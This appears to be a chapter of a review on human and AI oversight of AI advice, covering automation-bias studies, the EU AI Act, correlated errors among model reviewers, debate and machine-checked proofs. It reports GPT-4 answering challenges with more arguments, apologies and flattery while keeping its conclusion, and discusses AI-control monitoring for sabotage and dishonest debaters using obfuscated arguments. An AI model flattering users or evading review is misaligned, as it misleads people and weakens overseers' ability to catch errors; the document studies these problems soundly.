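*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for doctors, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason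 to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' own ratings were correct.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared their accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, not with unaided reading, so the drop in accuracy includes whatever help the right suggestions gave. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a product in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a hospital.

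A missing warning can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Experience sometimes gives more protection than it did in the mammogram experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a large benefit from further training, among 20 residents who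 assessed written breast-imaging cases. Both samples are small, but a hospital that tests its senior radiologists shouldn't assume that its junior doctors will do as well.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the AI with a human adviser would therefore not remove the problem.

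### Trials with language models

A language model's diagnosis can come with an explanation, unlike a mark on an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help radiologists. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the answers.

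| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain is statistically significant. Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect explanation.

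Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with or without the reasoning. The gain probably came mostly from the correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was correct more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists may have accepted a correct diagnosis more readily when they could see the reasoning behind it.

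Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in about 22% to 28% of all cases with the ranked list, compared with 6% to 8% with the diagnosis alone and about 6% with step-by-step reasoning. These figures multiply each format's error rate by how often radiologists followed its errors. A reader who sees five possibilities may feel less need to think of a sixth, even though a list looks like a careful way to present uncertain advice. The size of the difference is uncertain because each format gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses.

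Some of the radiologists would have made GPT-4's mistakes on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

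So at most 17 of the 56 percentage points came from the display, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Overall the assistant seems to have helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But the doctors had no reference works in either condition, and one of the three researchers has a link to the company that makes the assistant.

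Training people about AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases given to one group, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but they did worse with incorrect advice than with none.

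An approver who questions a chatbot's advice may get more arguments for it instead of discovering its errors. Walsh describes a study of this in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Researchers logged all 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When consultants challenged an answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments and appeals.

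GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. But this behaviour doesn't require a hidden aim, because a model with a sincere false belief can argue for it fluently, much as it would for a true one. The logs record what GPT-4 wrote, so they are weaker evidence of how often it changed anyone's mind. A consultant gets new evidence by checking a figure against the company's accounts, whereas asking the chatbot again may only produce a more persuasive argument for the same answer. Walsh therefore advises people to check facts outside the chat.

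### When people resist advice

The best evidence against automatic deference comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. Two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A classifier trained to distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the rest did little better than chance, so Tao and colleagues concluded that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text.

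That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did with wrong advice. If the chatbot is usually right, a doctor who defers to it and one who thinks independently will write similar notes. If it got 5% of diagnoses wrong and doctors adopted every error, the other 95% of the notes could look just as before, and a classifier could easily miss the difference. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Their notes agreed with its diagnosis in two thirds of cases, and most of the remaining notes contained no diagnosis.

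In other studies people seem to have ignored good advice. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions. The trial didn't test these explanations.

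Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. At a 90% success rate that chance is worth about 45 cents, but people who had seen one failure bid only 27 cents on average. At 50% it is worth about 25 cents, and people who had seen five failures bid 21. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions and might have expected to do so badly. But it suggests that people undervalued the tool more when it was more reliable, and that their bids changed much less than its value did.

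Approval rules tend not to account for under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. Suppose an approver stops 70 of 100 harmful answers but also rejects 495 (5%) of the 9,900 good ones. Her review is worthwhile only if a harmful decision does more than about seven times as much harm as a good answer does good, which is likely for advice about drug doses and unlikely for advice about restaurants.

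People and AI can also do better together than people alone. The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. Over-reliance may have caused some misses, but in this programme the benefits outweighed them.

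### Changes that help

Sánchez suggests that the mammography and diagnosis trials may differ because a radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that people defer more to an AI when its answers are harder to verify.

Rare errors make checking feel like wasted effort. If 1% of answers are wrong and a ten-minute check catches 80% of them, an approver spends about 21 hours checking for each error she catches. If the check takes 30 seconds, she spends about an hour. If only 0.1% of answers are wrong, both figures grow tenfold. A more accurate AI can therefore lead people to check it less, so the gain in safety may be smaller than the gain in accuracy.

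An interface can make answers easier to check by showing evidence along with the answer, or instead of it. In the earlier example, an assistant calculated a child's dose from a weight of 44 kilograms that should have been 44 pounds. A nurse who sees only "660 milligrams" has to redo the calculation to check it, and may use the same wrong weight. If the screen also shows "weight 44 kg" in large type, she can compare it with the small child in front of her. But even a quick check doesn't help if people skip it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had invented, though looking up a case takes only minutes.

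Explanations are less reliable than evidence that people can check for themselves. Sánchez warns that an after-the-fact explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer, and may raise trust without improving judgement. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, neither two common kinds of explanation nor showing the AI's uncertainty affected appropriate reliance. Format can still matter a great deal. Replacing the ranked list with either of the other formats would have more than halved the share of wrong diagnoses that Spitzer's radiologists followed.

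Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a way of supervising trainee doctors that requires the trainees to state their own reasoning first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, techniques that make people think before they accept an answer, among the changes that improved reliance, but they do not report by how much.

Two of the experiments above suggest an upper limit on how much it helps to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Breast-screening readers who worked alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39% when they had its prompts. If deciding first made them fully independent, they would find 32 more of every 100 such cancers. In the Spanish consultations, full independence would have cut the share of wrong suggestions that doctors matched from 55.8% to 38.8%, a reduction of about 30%. The doctors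 would have made the remaining errors anyway.

The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because people can abandon a right answer once they see wrong advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants gave their own answer first, and the results on whether they relied on the advice appropriately were still mixed. Deciding first also takes time. If radiologists had to read every scan in full before the AI did, they would lose much of the 44% reduction in reading workload in MASAI.

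It might at least help them keep their skills. In the three months before four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients could explain the fall. If the AI did cause it, routine use gradually weakens the skills of the people who are supposed to catch its errors.

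Approvers are more useful when they report the errors they catch. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to 100 doctors, and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them notices. If she can warn the others in time, approval limits the worst case, in which one mistake harms everyone at once. Without reports, even a frequent error can stay hidden. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an outside study found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time and couldn't see the overall error rate.

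### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, medicine, and parts of education and public administration as high-risk areas.

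The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency it calls automation bias. A stricter rule in *Article 14* covers systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement would be disproportionate. Even with this rule, two people who look at the same match may make the same mistake.

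These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law dated 8 July 2026 in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By then the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

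The trial with 44 trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias may not change what people do, which would make it a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides whether its pharmacist has two minutes or ten seconds for each prescription.

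*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes ways for regulators to test compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has an override button and that its overseer has attended a course. An experiment can measure the over-reliance rate by mixing known errors into realistic practice cases, but a precise estimate takes many cases. If overseers reject 70 of 100 planted errors, their true rejection rate is probably between 61% and 79%, but if they reject 14 of 20, it could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Overseers may also be more alert when they expect a test than during ordinary work.

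Even perfect compliance with approval requirements would miss many honest errors. The man who replaced his salt with bromide had consulted a general chatbot on his own, and no professional had to approve what it told him.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, criticises such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies require. He thinks the rules therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, give a false sense of security, and let vendors and public agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could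 go ahead.

In the expected-harm formula, a rule intended to lower a may therefore raise n, the number of decisions that depend on the AI, because agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have turned down. Approval can also raise a among the people who receive the advice. Suppose approvers stop 30 of 100 wrong answers, and patients act on 90% of approved advice but would have acted on only 60% of the same advice if it came directly from a machine. Then patients act on 63 wrong answers instead of 60. At these rates, approval reduces harm only if it stops more than a third of the wrong answers.

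Green's point about responsibility is also somewhat persuasive. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The person approving the advice can end up with most of the blame but little control over the system's design or the time available for each case.

Supporters of Article 14 can reply that it requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence. A regulator could read it as requiring the kind of evidence Green wants, though that depends on unfinished standards. Supporters can also cite evidence more recent than his article. In Spitzer's study, radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and MASAI showed that radiologists and AI can find more cancers together. But MASAI supports Green as much as it supports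 them, because the Swedish researchers tested one specific arrangement and measured what happened to the patients.

Another reply is that the person approving the advice often has information the AI lacks, such as a conversation on the ward or the size of the child in the bed. Removing the approver would remove the only protection against errors caused by missing that information. This is a good reason to keep her, but not to adopt a system whose other errors she can't catch.

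Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to rules that count a signature as a safeguard. A rule could address much of this objection by requiring approvers to catch a set share of planted errors under the same time pressure as their real work. For some tasks no approver would reach that share, and the agency would then have to make the advice more accurate or do without it.

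## Second models, debate and machine-checked proofs

A hospital whose pharmacists have no time to check every dose could give some of the checking to a second AI model. Researchers in AI control already propose having one model review another's work for signs of sabotage. The reviewer can also catch honest errors if it looks for mistakes as well, because the motive behind a dose doesn't affect whether it is wrong. But the reviewer helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the adviser.

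### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% of them if their misses are independent (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they tend to overlook the same things, the figure is higher. In general, the share of errors that both miss is

**m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))**

- m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that each reviewer misses.
- r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors.

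The product m₁ × m₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest of the formula is the extra overlap from correlation. When each reviewer misses 20%, the square root is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. In the earlier example of 100 harmful answers, a single reviewer would let 20 through. A second reviewer with this correlation reduces that to about 14, compared with 4 if the two were independent.

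Correlation between two models' errors weakens review more when errors are rare. Suppose an adviser and a reviewer are each wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions, and the reviewer answers every question itself and objects whenever it disagrees. The adviser gets 100 out of 10,000 answers wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the reviewer makes the same mistake about once and objects to the other 99. If the correlation is 0.6, it makes the same mistake about 60 times.

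### How often models share mistakes

Leading models' errors have correlations of about this size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

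Switching to another company's model made little difference. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The average fell to 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a much weaker, small open one. The table applies the formula to 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an adviser that gets 80 of them wrong, using error rates and correlations close to those Hossain and colleagues measured.

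| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation with adviser | Wrong answers caught | Right answers wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches more of the adviser's errors, even though it is wrong a third of the time. But somebody has to check 348 objections to find the 44 that are justified, and a busy pharmacist would soon start to ignore them. Half of the leading model's objections are justified, so it may be the better reviewer in practice.

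Some of the measured correlation of 0.56 may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. When the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error. If 3% of the key were wrong, otherwise independent judges with an apparent error rate of 8% would show a correlation of about 0.3. That could explain a good part of the 0.56, but probably not all of it.

Other tests also show that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or of similar size agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate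 models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for developer and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy, using a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%, so a company that used this judge to choose between them as advisers would have picked the less accurate model.

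### Panels of models

Adding more reviewers gives less protection than their number suggests. If the average correlation between n reviewers is r, they carry about as much information as

**n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagree about such questions, so some of these errors are open to dispute.

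When models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested voting on whether answers were correct, the best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

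A panel may be more useful for flagging answers to check than for choosing an answer by vote. On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. A lawyer who investigated every disagreement could therefore in principle find all the errors except those on the remaining 1.6%. Fifteen models will disagree often, so this would take a lot of time, but the lawyer can use fewer models and start with the questions where most is at stake.

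Shared mistakes also limit the safety gained from using many different models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt poorly qualified, so not all of the gap is error. But a qualified applicant whom one model underrated would probably have had trouble with the others. Patients could have the same problem even if their hospitals use different AI advisers.

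### Reviewers that trust their tools

Two models can also make the same error because both read the same wrong information. In the earlier dosing example, a reviewer that reads the child's weight from the same faulty record will confirm the overdose, no matter how differently it was trained.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this problem in models that check computer code for security flaws. They gave eleven model configurations C or C++ functions along with notes in the style of an automatic code analyser, some of them false. When a note described a missing safety check as present, the model's detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. When a note described a check as missing although it was present, accuracy never fell significantly, and the models tended to look for the check and find it.

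Telling the models to treat the notes with suspicion didn't reliably help. It worked better to add a separate step in which a model checked each note against the code and the reviewer then saw which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model and by half as much for a second, though the second gain could have been due to chance. So designers of a review system should concentrate on information that looks normal, such as a plausible weight in a patient's record, because the reviewer is likely to accept it unchecked.

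Giving the reviewer a different question from the adviser's can also help. Okumura found that four leading models did not differ significantly in how often they omitted warnings about weak evidence from practical advice, so a second model asked for the same advice would probably omit the same warning. Okumura therefore suggests having one model make the proposal and another examine the proposal's reasoning about cause and effect.

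### Random and systematic error

Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper than building a panel, and it removes some errors but not others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. If the right figure is 10 and a model's estimates average 13 with a standard deviation of 4, its mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Averaging 16 independent estimates divides the variance by 16, which reduces the mean squared error to 9 + 1 = 10. More estimates can't bring it below 9, because averaging doesn't reduce bias.

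Hägele and colleagues confirmed this on difficult science questions by averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. They point out that an AI acting in the world usually can't repeat an action, because the first attempt changes things. Advice is easier to repeat, since a user can ask an oracle the same question 16 times before acting.

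A majority vote can make a wrong answer more likely when the error is systematic. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 70% of attempts, the majority of 15 attempts will be right about 95% of the time. But if it answers correctly on only 30% of attempts, the vote lowers the user's chance of getting the right answer from 30% to about 5%, and the user also sees most of the attempts agree.

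Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance, which they call "error-incoherence", grows as models reason for longer or take more actions. Larger models had a smaller share of this error on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size. The team suggests that failures of very capable AIs may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, repeated sampling could remove many of the errors in long, complicated advice.

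Critics object that the measure merges failures that have little in common. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* notes that an almost perfect model counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. The post also argues that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a model's inclinations. This matters for honest error because the measure counts an adviser as biased whether it has learned a wrong drug limit or deliberately states one. In a reply to the post, a member of the team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured.

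Another criticism is that "incoherent" failures have several causes. A model may lose track of a fact it read much earlier in a long task, never look for a fact it needed, or have all the facts and weigh them badly. Repeating the important facts just before the decision could fix the first problem, and prompting the model to ask questions could fix the second. Averaging the answers from several attempts won't supply a fact that was missing from all of them.

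### Debate

Sometimes nobody can judge an answer directly, because it rests on more reasoning than a person can follow. Debate is a proposed solution, and one form of scalable oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe a version that narrows a large question to a small one. It works roughly like this:

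1. One AI answers a question and gives the claims that support its answer.
2. A second AI disputes one of those claims.
3. The first AI supports the disputed claim with smaller claims, and the second disputes one of these. They repeat this until the disagreement is simple enough for a person to check.
4. The judge decides who is right about that last point, and that AI wins.
5. During training, the winner receives a reward, so both models should learn to make claims that survive criticism.

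In a debate over whether a bridge can carry 60 tonnes, the dispute might narrow to one beam and then to its grade of steel. The judge can look up the grade in the builder's records, even without being able to redo the whole calculation. Researchers developed debate mainly to stop AIs from deceiving people, but it can also expose honest mistakes because the judge rules on the steel rather than on anyone's motives.

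Experiments suggest that debate helps people correct their judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, then read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned side in three short turns. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one side, there was no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

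The starting figure is low because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to about 70%. These gains would be valuable to someone with no better way to check an answer, but the remaining error rates are far too high for a hospital.

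AI judges had mixed results in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges sided with the debater that exploited a cognitive bias about 62% of the time. The few who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but looking for inconsistencies takes little effort.

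*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format that suits advice better, because neither model has to defend an assigned side. One model proposes a solution, a second says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. On programming and logic problems, the second model's criticism helped the judge in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct ones about as often as before.

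In the other two combinations, the critic recognised wrong solutions no better than the judge did, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. This explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five combinations. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over the critic's opening statement alone, so an organisation could get most of the benefit from one good critique. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a related approach, in which models work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check.

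### When both debaters are wrong

Debate exposes a mistake only if one of the debaters can find it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, one side always defended the true statement. An engineer who has one AI critique another's answer to a real question has no guarantee that either will defend the right answer. If the same textbook error has misled both AIs, a critic that is free to agree will do so, and the engineer will see two systems endorse the wrong answer. A critic that has to object may find the real flaw by chance, but it could just as easily attack a sound part of the argument.

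Discussion can also spread one model's error to the others. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer questions, read one another's responses and revise, with no separate judge. For comparison, other copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing any others. Discussion improved accuracy by about one percentage point or less over a simple vote on the first answers. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than among the copies that worked alone.

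A copy had often, in effect, changed its answer before it wrote any reasoning. When the researchers made one of the models answer immediately after reading the others' responses, 65% of its eventual changes were already in place. The explanations it wrote afterwards were therefore poor evidence that it had worked through the arguments. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that models reinforcing one another's false assumptions accounted for 65% of the failures in a manual review of 100 failed discussions of this kind. Anyone who uses a group of models should record each model's answer before it sees the others', because agreement at that point is better evidence than agreement after a discussion.

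Long arguments can also contain a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues discuss these "obfuscated arguments", which a dishonest debater could use to force a draw and a sincere debater could produce by accident. They describe a newer form of debate meant to make such arguments a losing strategy, in which one AI breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each claim is. The method gives no answer if small changes in those probabilities would greatly change the result. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the human judgments are reliable enough to reward right answers, which is doubtful if people commonly make the same mistake as the AI.

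How well any such check works depends partly on the person doing it. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets through a single check at most 15% of the time, and through three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. For some questions, a computer can bring both rates very close to zero.

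### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks mathematical proofs. The author writes the claim and every step of its proof in a formal language, and the software checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, rejecting the proof if any step fails. The same proof gets the same result whether its author is honest, careless or a scheming AI, so nobody needs to know the author's motives or competence.

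In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. The agents exposed errors, most of them minor, in the arguments that human experts had published. A panel of AI reviewers that had learned the subject from the same books might well have repeated these errors, but the proof-checking software could not accept a step that didn't follow.

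The same month, an AI at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (The New York Times, 2026, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of logical conditions. Many results showing that other problems are hard relied on this hypothesis or a stronger version of it. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

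An adviser that relied on the hypothesis a month earlier could have sincerely told a user that no faster method existed for some problem. Other models would probably have agreed, since the hypothesis was a standard assumption in the papers they were trained on. A checked proof can overturn such a shared belief because the check doesn't depend on how many experts or models hold it.

The refutation also shows a limit of proof. A proof that "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" can still be valid, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to think the problem is hard. A proof assistant checks only the steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, so people still have to check whether the assumptions are true.

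People who rely on a machine-checked proof have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A hospital might want proof that its dosing software never gives an adult more than 4 grams of paracetamol in any 24 hours. If the formal statement limits the dose per calendar date instead, the software could give 4 grams shortly before midnight and 4 grams shortly after, and the proof would still pass. When the same AI writes both the statement and the proof, it can make an honest mistake in the statement, where the proof checker won't catch it. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and a pharmacist who can't follow the proof may still notice that the limit resets at midnight.

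Most practical advice has no complete certificate of this kind. For the child whose weight was wrong in the record, software can prove that 15 × 44 = 660, but it can't prove that she weighs 44 kilograms. For a bridge, it can prove that a design meets a stated load limit, but the builders may still have used weaker steel than the design specifies. In both cases, a proof rules out errors in the calculation, so people have fewer things to check.

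Some everyday answers are easy to check even without a formal proof. A manager who asks an AI for a staff rota can use a simple program to confirm that it covers every shift and gives nobody two shifts at once. It is probably worth asking for answers in a form that such a program can check wherever possible. But no program can confirm that a patient will tolerate a new drug. The best evidence for that is how similar patients responded to it.

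## Testing, staged release and audits of results

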